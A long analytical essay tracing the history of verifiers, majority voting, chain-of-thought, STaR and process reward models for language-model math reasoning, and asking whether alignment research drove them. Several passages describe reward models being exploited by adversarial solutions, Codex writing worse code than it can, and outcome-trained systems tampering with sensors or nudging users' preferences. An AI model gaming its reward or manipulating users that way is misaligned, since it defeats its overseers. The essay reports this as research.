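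### What 100 attempts bought

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain from the verifier as roughly equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI's announcement also included a small comparison in which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a sample of the problems and its system scored 55%.

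The smaller model took less computation to train but more to use. If the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, and all solutions are about equally long, then writing and checking 100 solutions takes about 2 × 100 × 6 billion = 1,200 billion units of computation. One solution from the large model takes 175 billion. So the small system matched a model 30 times its size by using about seven times as much computation on each question. Jones was measuring the same kind of trade-off in Hex, but Cobbe and colleagues reported theirs as a gain in model size and didn't work out the rate of exchange.

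The gain also depended on having enough data. With only a small part of the training set, the verifier didn't help, and the researchers thought it was memorizing final answers. The larger verifier needed fewer training problems before it helped.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This means a small verifier can be useful, but Cobbe and colleagues took it as a hint that the verifier was often relying on coarse signs of a good solution instead of checking the work thoroughly.

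With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until about 400 samples per problem and then started to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Snell later had the same problem with a PRM.

Verifiers remained useful as the models improved. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 68.2% on GSM8K after training on artificial problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5. A verifier trained partly on the original GSM8K problems raised this to 81.5%. The 2021 extrapolation had called for a model several million times larger to reach 80%, but it assumed that everything except size would stay the same. Better data closed more of the gap than the verifier did. The OpenAI team's pessimism about scaling may have led it to a useful method, but the team underestimated what small models could learn.

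### The arithmetic of best-of-N

Accuracy can fall when a program has more solutions to choose from, because the chance of finding a right solution is separate from the chance of choosing it.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has the same chance *p* of being right, and that the attempts are independent. All *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

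For a hard problem with *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one independent attempt is correct is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 63.4% with 100 and 98.2% with 400. A perfect verifier would always select a correct attempt if there was one, so accuracy would equal these percentages.

The formula doesn't work for the average score on a test, though. The 6-billion-parameter model solved about 20% of GSM8K problems with one guess. If it had a 20% chance on every problem, 100 guesses at each would almost certainly include a right answer to all of them. If it always solved a fifth of the problems and never solved the others, it would still solve only a fifth after 100 guesses. Real models fall between these extremes, so researchers have to measure the benefit of repeated guesses directly.

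Now let the verifier make mistakes. Say that it accepts a right solution with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and that the program returns one of the accepted solutions at random. With many attempts, the chance that the returned solution is right approaches

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

The formula no longer contains *N*, so past a certain point more attempts make no difference. Suppose *p* is 1% again, and the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The program is then right only 8.3% of the time, because there are 99 wrong solutions for every right one. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong solutions, the figure rises to 47.6%, so a verifier for hard problems has to be very good at rejecting wrong solutions.

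This explains a plateau but not a decline. For a decline, the verifier has to prefer some wrong solutions to the right ones. Suppose it ranks right solutions above nearly all wrong ones, but one attempt in 10,000 is a wrong solution that gets a higher score than any right one. Call this probability *q*. The program then succeeds only if it draws at least one right solution and none of these high-scoring wrong ones, which happens with probability

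$$(1-q)^N - (1-p-q)^N$$

| Attempts | At least one is right | The returned one is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| 400 | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| 3,200 | 100.0% | 72.6% |

At 100 attempts the flaw barely lowers the success rate. The rate peaks at about 460 attempts and then falls, because by then the program has nearly always found a right solution, and extra attempts mostly add chances to draw a bad one. The numbers are invented, and a different *q* would move the peak, but the example shows how a verifier can look nearly perfect in a small test and still fail in a larger search.

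Cobbe and colleagues partly fixed this problem by letting the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. A wrong solution with an unusually high score can then lose to several correct ones ranked just below it. Letting only the top three to five solutions vote worked best with 100 samples, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

### Was it alignment research?

Cobbe and colleagues wrote the paper to diagnose where language models fail at reasoning and to find methods that improve faster with scale. OpenAI's announcement describes producing correct arguments and recognizing incorrect ones as challenges on the way to more general AI. Neither text proposes the verifier as a way for people to supervise a system whose work they can't check. The closest they come is noting that people can read solutions in ordinary language more easily than bare equations, and that the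 token-by-token scores show where the verifier gained or lost confidence.

The citations don't support the oversight account either. The references are mostly about mathematics problems and language models, and none cover amplification, debate or OpenAI's own research on learning from human feedback. The closest to human-feedback research is a 2020 paper by Nichols, Gao and Gomez, who had a language model write several continuations of a story and used a ranker trained on workers' preferences to pick one.

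But the list doesn't support the game-search account either. It leaves out AlphaGo, expert iteration and even OpenAI's own GPT-f, whose value function also learned from whether attempts succeeded. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* points out the "obvious parallel" between the generator and verifier and AlphaGo's two networks. The parallel is real, but nothing in the paper shows that the researchers worked from it. They may well have known about GPT-f, since Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-f paper, was among the people OpenAI thanked for feedback on the announcement.

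The GSM8K paper's author list is the best evidence for a link with oversight. Six of its twelve authors (Cobbe, Kosaraju, Hilton, Nakano, Hesse and Schulman) are also listed as WebGPT authors in TalkRL's notes to an interview with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is listed last on both papers. WebGPT, also from 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, answered questions with citations and learned from people's judgments of its answers. Schulman and Hilton were also authors of InstructGPT, a 2022 project that used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, according to the author list that PlayPodcasts gives. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who were much more closely associated with alignment, worked on InstructGPT but aren't listed on the GSM8K paper.

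WebGPT had an oversight problem because the people rating its answers often knew little about the subject. Schulman says in the 2022 interview with TalkRL that it would have been very hard for them to judge the answers without the citations. WebGPT also used nearly the same procedure as the mathematics project. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used it for best-of-N selection. The GSM8K verifier did the same job, but its training labels came from comparing solutions with a known answer instead of from raters' preferences.

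Both methods also had the same weaknesses. Schulman says that a model trained against a reward model will exploit its errors and eventually find adversarial examples. Something similar happened with GSM8K beyond 400 samples. He was also frustrated that a rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers and produce only one bit of usable information about which was better. The extra ratings his team collected barely helped. The GSM8K labels also gave only one bit for a whole solution, a limitation that process supervision would later address.

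The two projects shared people and a method at about the same time, so they probably influenced each other. It's less clear that the verifier was a product of alignment research. Schulman says he took up human feedback because GPT-3 was remarkably smart and the next challenge was to make it useful. He defines alignment as getting a model to try to do the right thing, which is broad enough to cover most efforts to improve a language model's answers. The GSM8K verifier might count as alignment research by that definition, but we would then learn very little from the label about why OpenAI built it.

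Even if human-feedback research did lead to the GSM8K verifier, other researchers were developing a similar method. *Generate & Rank*, which Shen and colleagues released in September 2021, a month before the GSM8K paper, trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to rank them. Cobbe and colleagues call it concurrent work and acknowledge that the approaches are fundamentally similar. The GSM8K paper differs in using separate models for the two tasks and in writing solutions in ordinary language instead of mathematical expressions. Without OpenAI, the trained verifier would have appeared at about the same time. The comparison with a model 30 times larger would probably have taken longer, since few groups in 2021 had a 175-billion-parameter model.

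## Written-out reasoning, voting and running the code, 2021–2022

OpenAI's verifier needed a second model and hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions. Between July 2021 and June 2022, researchers at several organizations found ways to improve a model's answers without a verifier. They had the model write out its working, chose the most common of many answers, or tested the programs it wrote by running them. By March 2022, a group at Stanford and Google was training a model on its own successful reasoning.

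### Scratchpads

Language models in 2021 could write short programs but were bad at predicting what those programs would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so cannot spend longer on a harder problem before it answers. Other researchers had designed special networks with adjustable computation time. Nye and colleagues, at Google, kept the ordinary network and trained it to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before its answer.

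To add 29 and 57, the model writes in a scratchpad that 9 + 7 gives a 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives an 8, and finally the answer, 86. The researchers trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits. Models with scratchpads learned to add once they were large enough, while even the largest model without one failed. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models with scratchpads improved with size and those without failed completely.

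Scratchpad examples spell out every step, so they also give a model more information during training. To check whether this explained the improvement, the researchers took models trained with scratchpads and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training did not significantly improve their direct answers. The improvement therefore probably came mostly from writing out the steps while answering, which uses test-time compute.

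Nye and colleagues then had a 137-billion-parameter model predict, line by line, what real Python programs would do. With few training examples, the model got 5.1% of tasks right using the scratchpad, against 10.3% when answering directly. They next had the model write 80 programs for each training task, ran them, and trained on the actual record of each run. Accuracy rose to 17.3% with the scratchpad and fell to 5.1% for direct answers. Running the programs gave the researchers correct working that they didn't have to write themselves, even when a program failed at its original task.

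They also named a "clear next step", which was to reward a model for correct answers through reinforcement learning and let it work out for itself what to write. This is close to how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero three years later, except that they wanted bigger rewards for shorter scratchpads, whereas R1-Zero's answers grew longer.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their reasoning without further training. They used few-shot prompting, putting a few solved examples in front of the question. Such examples normally contain only a question and an answer, but Wei and colleagues added the working. In one example, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The working is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11.

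Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. OpenAI's best verifier system had scored 55% with a model a third the size.

The technique needed a large model. It lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 4.9% to 4.1%, but raised that of the 62-billion version from 9.6% to 29.9%. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and most of those with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse than when they answered directly. This supports the view that progress depended on stronger underlying models. Someone who had tried the same prompts on a typical language model of 2019 would probably have concluded that they didn't work.

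Wei and colleagues also tested why it worked, using LaMDA, an older Google model:

| What the model writes | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the model extra tokens without content, and they didn't help. More computation alone therefore wasn't enough, at least for a model that hadn't been trained to use the dots. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the model was using the steps it had written.

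The researchers read 50 of LaMDA's solutions with correct final answers and found that the reasoning was correct in 48, while the other two reached the answer by coincidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that a right answer to this kind of problem is a fairly good sign of correct reasoning, which people rely on when they reward a model only for its final answers.

Scratchpads and chains of thought do not involve the kind of search AlphaGo used. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they do not keep alternative candidates open. The model writes a single line of reasoning and cannot switch to another.

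### Letting the answers vote

Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same Google researchers, introduced majority voting under the name self-consistency. They kept the worked examples in the prompt, sampled up to 40 solutions instead of taking the single greedy one, and returned the most common final answer.

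In one of their examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between them. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of the sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

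Whether voting helps depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose that a model answers 25 on 40% of its attempts (the numbers are invented). In one version of the story, its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers. In another, it always makes the same mistake and answers 40. If ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote comes out right is:

| Samples | Mistakes scattered | Always the same mistake |
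| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

In both versions, five samples include a right answer 92% of the time, so a perfect verifier would do equally well on either. Voting makes the right answer nearly certain in the first version, but in the second it does worse than a single guess.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the general result. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the right answer, *p*ₖ the probability of wrong answer *k*, and *N* the number of samples. If the right answer is the most probable one, then

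$$P(\text{vote is right}) \geq 1 - \sum_{k \geq 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

If some wrong answer *k* is more probable than the right one, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) < e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

With enough samples, the vote on each problem is almost always right or almost always wrong. Accuracy on a whole test therefore levels off at roughly the share of problems where the model's most probable answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that gains flattened quickly, and they recommended 5 or 10 samples to get most of the benefit without much computation.

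On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method helped every model the researchers tried, but the small ones gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. The researchers also tried choosing the solution with the highest probability under the model, which helped much less than voting. The model assigned about equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so those probabilities were a poor verifier.

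It is tempting to conclude that voting beat the trained verifier, but the two teams used different models:

| System | Training on GSM8K | Samples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) with a verifier | 7,500 problems | 100 | 55% |
| code-davinci-001 with voting | none | 40 | 23.4% |
| PaLM (540 billion) with voting | none | 40 | 74.4% |
| code-davinci-002 with voting | none | 40 | 78.0% |

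The two code-davinci models are OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues list as versions of GPT-3. The older one did far worse with voting than GPT-3 did with a verifier, but the comparison is unfair to voting because Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on GSM8K and given it a calculator. A fair test would apply both methods to the same samples from the same model. Still, these figures show that someone with a strong enough model could pass the verifier's score without training anything. Voting wasn't entirely new, since Cobbe and colleagues had taken a vote among the solutions their verifier ranked highest five months earlier.

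Google used voting again in Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that voting among 64 solutions raised the largest model's score from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. On GSM8K, voting among 40 solutions raised it from 58.8% to 78.5%. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had warned that models generating a single solution per problem would need an exorbitant number of parameters to reach even moderate performance on MATH. Minerva solved a third of the MATH problems that way only eight months later.

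### Running the code

Voting works only when software can compare the answers. Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so voting doesn't work the same way for code, but a computer can run it.

In July 2021, before any of the work above, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on Python code from GitHub. To test them, the researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests on about 70% of the problems.

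The measure here is pass@*k*, as in the apple example. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem, counted the correct ones, and averaged the results over all the problems. One problem in the paper, which asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text, has a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. If exactly one of 200 programs is correct, a random 100 of them include it half the time, so pass@100 is 50%. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, gives 39%, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased.

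For HumanEval, the unit tests identify the correct program. The researchers measured how much the tests were worth using Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions:

| How to choose among 100 programs | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, no choice | 37.7% |
| Highest average token probability | 44.5% |
| Passes the unit tests | 77.5% |

Users often have no complete set of tests for the program they want, but programming contest problems come with a few example inputs and outputs. Codex solved 4.1% of introductory contest problems with one attempt. When the researchers generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed the three given examples, one program picked from the remainder was correct 22.8% of the time. DeepMind's AlphaCode took this approach further. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) attributes much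 of the system's roughly median performance in programming contests to generating a very large number of programs, then filtering and clustering them down to a small set.

Codex has more to do with alignment than scratchpads or voting do. In a section on misalignment, Chen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, show that Codex writes worse code than it can when the prompt contains subtle bugs, even when it is told to write correct code. They also trained a model to describe what a piece of code does, for safety reasons, since it could reveal the intent behind generated code. When they used this model to pick the best program, it did worse than token probabilities. But they justified repeated sampling and unit tests by the way programmers work, making several attempts, fixing bugs and running tests. Safety was an important concern in the project, but the useful method doesn't seem to have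 come from it.

OpenAI's mathematics verifier may have come as much from the work on Codex as from WebGPT. Half of the twelve GSM8K authors had worked on WebGPT, which ties them to research on human feedback. The other six (Bavarian, Mark Chen, Jun, Kaiser, Plappert and Tworek) all co-wrote the Codex paper, and Hesse worked on both WebGPT and Codex. The Codex paper showed that 100 samples and a reliable test could more than double a model's score. Three months later, people from the same team helped train a verifier to choose among 100 solutions to problems that had no unit tests.

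### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Voting and unit tests improve the answer but leave the model as it was. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used correct answers to change the model itself. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten worked examples. It runs as follows:

1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
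2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If it succeeds, keep that too, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model.

Without the third step, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, and progress stops once it can't solve any new ones.

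Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. At first it added two-digit numbers with less than 1% accuracy. After 16 rounds it scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, which was 12.5 points higher than the same model trained to answer directly and about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

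The paper also shows that this procedure approximates reinforcement learning. Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If *r̂* is the reasoning it writes for question *x*, *ŷ* its answer and *y* the correct one, the direction in which to adjust the parameters is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) \cdot \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

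The indicator 𝟙 is zero for every wrong answer, so wrong attempts drop out, as in the second step of STaR. On the earlier apple problem, STaR would train on the one correct sample and ignore the other four, while DeepSeek's formula also pushes the model away from those four. Apart from that difference, STaR already had the central feature of RLVR in March 2022, since it evaluated the reasoning only by automatically checking the answer.

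Like all outcome supervision, STaR can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, and STaR trains the model on whatever reasoning came before a correct guess. The hints make this worse because they let the model justify an answer it couldn't have found.

Researchers still use STaR as a baseline, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI used it to build o1. *EpiCaR* (2026), for example, takes STaR as its main iterative baseline and notes that this kind of training often makes models worse at judging when they are likely to be right.

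### Motives, citations and unpublished ideas

In STaR, the engineering line clearly drew on game research. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues had developed for Hex, as an inspiration. They applied its training loop to written reasoning, but replaced the tree search with a fixed answer key and left out the value function. They also discuss OpenAI's work on formal proofs, including GPT-f, and point out that many subjects have no proof checker.

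The other three Google papers show no such influence, and none of them discusses amplification, debate or AlphaGo. Nye and colleagues wanted models that understand code, and the work they cite on variable computation is about neural network design. Wei and colleagues wanted to elicit reasoning that making models larger hadn't produced on its own. They do list the "interpretable window" that a chain of thought offers into the model's behavior as one of its four advantages. They also cite InstructGPT, to identify the GPT-3 models they tested and as an example of giving models instructions. Wang and colleagues compare voting with verifiers and other ways of choosing text.

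Missing citations are weak evidence, though. The GSM8K paper doesn't cite Codex, even though seven people worked on both. The timing is more informative. Cobbe and colleagues reported in October 2021 that written working roughly quadrupled a model's accuracy, Nye and colleagues followed within about two months, and Wei and colleagues in January 2022. By the end of March, Nye and colleagues had proposed rewarding correct answers, Wang and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning on the results of a vote, and Zelikman and colleagues had built STaR. If any one of these papers had not been written, the idea would probably still have arrived within months, but the 540-billion-parameter model that made the results so striking would have been harder to replace.

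Some people may have had the ideas earlier without publishing them. Richard Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for exploring the behavior of language models, knew of chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common. A second-hand report is weaker evidence than a dated paper, but this one is plausible because anyone with access to a large enough model could have found the technique by trying different prompts. If the report is right, Google deserves less counterfactual credit for discovering the technique and more for measuring its effects and publicizing it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, reports that similar ideas went unpublished in early 2023. All the papers above were public by then, so his report can't show that anyone had the ideas before those papers, but it does suggest that more people were thinking along these lines than the published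 work indicates.

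## Grading each step of a solution, 2022–2023

STaR trained a model on any reasoning that reached the right answer, even by luck. That does little harm in school arithmetic, but some safety researchers thought training AI systems on results alone would become dangerous as the systems grew more capable. They wanted people to judge the reasoning itself. DeepMind tested this idea on mathematics problems in November 2022, and OpenAI in May 2023. Their two papers are the best evidence that oversight research contributed to reasoning models.

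### The argument for supervising process

Ought (2022), a research organization building an AI research assistant, made the general case for supervising an AI system's steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. In a process-based system, people understand how a task is divided and supervise the work on each piece, whereas training an outcome-based system adjusts all the parts together to get the best final result.

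Their practical reason was that outcomes are difficult or impossible to collect for tasks such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, but people can still judge whether a forecast rests on sound reasoning. Their safety reason was that an outcome measure is usually only a stand-in for what people want. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is an easier way for a capable system to score well than doing the job, training on outcomes will eventually push it to do so.

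The DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) explained how feedback on individual actions could remove an assistant's incentive to change its users' preferences. Suppose an assistant's reward is the total satisfaction that its users report over many conversations. The assistant could increase this reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant could still change those preferences, but its training would not reward it for doing so.

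The drawback of grading each step is that someone has to understand the steps. A program can improve a computer chip's layout by measuring power consumption and area, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Uesato and colleagues cited amplification and debate as ways for AI to help people understand more. One of those colleagues, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the debate proposal. The 2021 GSM8K paper has no such citations, so the link with oversight research is much better documented for the Uesato paper.

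Stuhlmüller and Byun didn't expect process supervision to win easily. They conceded that training a whole system on a single metric can almost always improve that metric, and that this approach had beaten more structured systems in vision and language. But they thought impressive results from process-based feedback might change researchers' tastes. In the forum version of the post, Ought gives most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, who was first author on the DeepMind paper seven months later.

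### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also the "trace error" rate, which is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Checking only the final answer misses these wrong steps. In one of their examples, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12, the right answer for two days.

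The researchers trained one version of the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, and counted this as process supervision because the model learned from every step. They gave another version only five worked examples, then used STaR's method to train it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose among them by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a verifier's scores.

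They built an outcome verifier, as Cobbe and colleagues had, and a process reward model (PRM). To train the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

| What the model learned from | How the system chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
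| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two versions of the model got about the same number of answers right, but the one that had learned only from right answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to them. This supports the safety argument, since checking only final answers would have missed most of the difference. The trace figures are noisy, though. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

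The last two rows are less favorable to process supervision. With the same generator, the PRM did only slightly better than the outcome verifier, even at avoiding trace errors. The outcome verifier seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad behavior can be an effective way to get a highly rated result.

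DeepMind also used verifiers to train the generator by expert iteration, a training loop from Go and Hex. In one version, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step and the process reward model picked the best, until the solution was complete. The model then learned to imitate these solutions, and ended up with 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% trace errors. Training on whole solutions that the outcome verifier had picked worked about as well, giving 12.7% and 3.4%. DeepMind had therefore trained a language model using feedback on steps by late 2022, but human step labels gave it no clear advantage.

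Earlier in 2022, Yifei Li and colleagues had already worked on step-level verifiers, labelling steps automatically by matching the steps' intermediate numerical results. When Uesato and colleagues tried this method, 15.9% of answers were wrong, slightly more than with the PRM trained on human labels. The idea of grading steps therefore didn't depend on the DeepMind project, although the careful measurement of trace errors probably did.

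### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

OpenAI collected about 80 times as many step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team took a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human feedback and taught it to write solutions with one step per line. The problems came from MATH, the set of competition problems on which Minerva had scored 50.3%.

Contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be valid but subtly misleading. The contractors could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one approach. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training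 set and kept the remaining 500 for testing.

Labels were expensive, and a solution with an obvious blunder teaches a verifier little. The researchers therefore looked for convincing wrong solutions:

1. Sample many solutions to each problem.
2. Keep mainly those with a wrong final answer.
3. Show contractors the ones that the current PRM scores highest.
4. Retrain the PRM on the new labels and repeat.

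If the PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong final answer, it must have missed at least one mistake. In a simulation with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen in roughly this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. The method needs an answer key to find the wrong solutions, so OpenAI used outcomes to decide which solutions should get process supervision.

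A PRM scores steps, but best-of-N needs one score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If *p*ₜ is the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct, a solution with *T* steps gets

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Step scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 give 0.93. If the third step scores only 0.40, the total drops to 0.38, even though the other steps look fine. GPT-f multiplied its goals' probabilities for the same reason. Multiplying also penalizes length. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.67, although none of them looks suspicious.

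The researchers sampled 1,860 solutions to each MATH test problem. They also tried 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions each:

| How to choose a solution | MATH subset | Recent exams and competitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome verifier | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. It regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. Among the newer questions, the outcome verifier did worse than voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and beat it overall only because of the mathematics competitions.

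Grading steps accounted for less than half of the progress since Minerva, however. GPT-4 with majority voting already scored about 19 points higher than Minerva had with voting. The outcome verifier added about 3 points to that, and the PRM another 6. OpenAI's voting result also benefited from extra mathematical training and many more samples, neither of which involved grading steps.

### Why the two results differ

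DeepMind found that process and outcome supervision led to similarly accurate final answers, while Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. They attributed the difference mainly to the number of labels. In their smaller experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches DeepMind's result. Process supervision did better when both had plenty of data.

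The problems were also harder. On a hard problem, most attempts contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong tells the verifier very little. Suppose that 80% of the solutions to an easy problem are right, and that a wrong one has its first mistake in any of 4 steps with equal probability. For a hard problem, suppose that only 5% are right and that there are 10 steps. The average information per solution, in bits (one bit settles an even yes-or-no question), is then:

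| Problem | Right or wrong | Right, or where the first mistake is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Hard | 0.29 | 3.44 |

Finding the first mistake gives about 1.6 times as much information on the easy problem and 12 times as much on the hard one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same method might make little difference on GSM8K and a larger one on MATH.

OpenAI's main comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the PRM and the outcome verifier were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues checked it by training smaller models on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They compared step labels from the PRM, whole-solution labels from the PRM, and labels from the answer key. Step labels worked best and the answer key worst. Part of the advantage therefore came from no longer rewarding solutions that reached the right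 answer through faulty reasoning, and the rest from knowing where the mistake was. In his talk for OpenAI, Lightman said that a lot more data might let outcome supervision close the second part of the gap. If so, step labels reduce the data needed to train a good verifier but aren't essential.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares outcome and process reward models in 14 domains, and its results go against the usual assumption that process reward models are better.

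### A better verifier, but no reinforcement learning

Lightman and colleagues trained and tested verifiers but deliberately did not use them to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which they called a natural next step. Besides training the generator on the extra mathematical text, they only fine-tuned it briefly, on solutions with correct final answers, to teach it the line-by-line format. Their paper is therefore evidence about how to choose among solutions. It doesn't show that rewarding each step teaches a model to reason at length, as o1 later did.

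This also limits what the paper can show about safety. OpenAI's announcement says process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but no generator in these experiments was trained that way. The researchers judged solutions only by their final answers and didn't report errors in the reasoning. DeepMind's smaller study is therefore better evidence on whether process supervision improves the reasoning itself, while OpenAI's is better evidence that it improves accuracy, a result the company called a "negative alignment tax".

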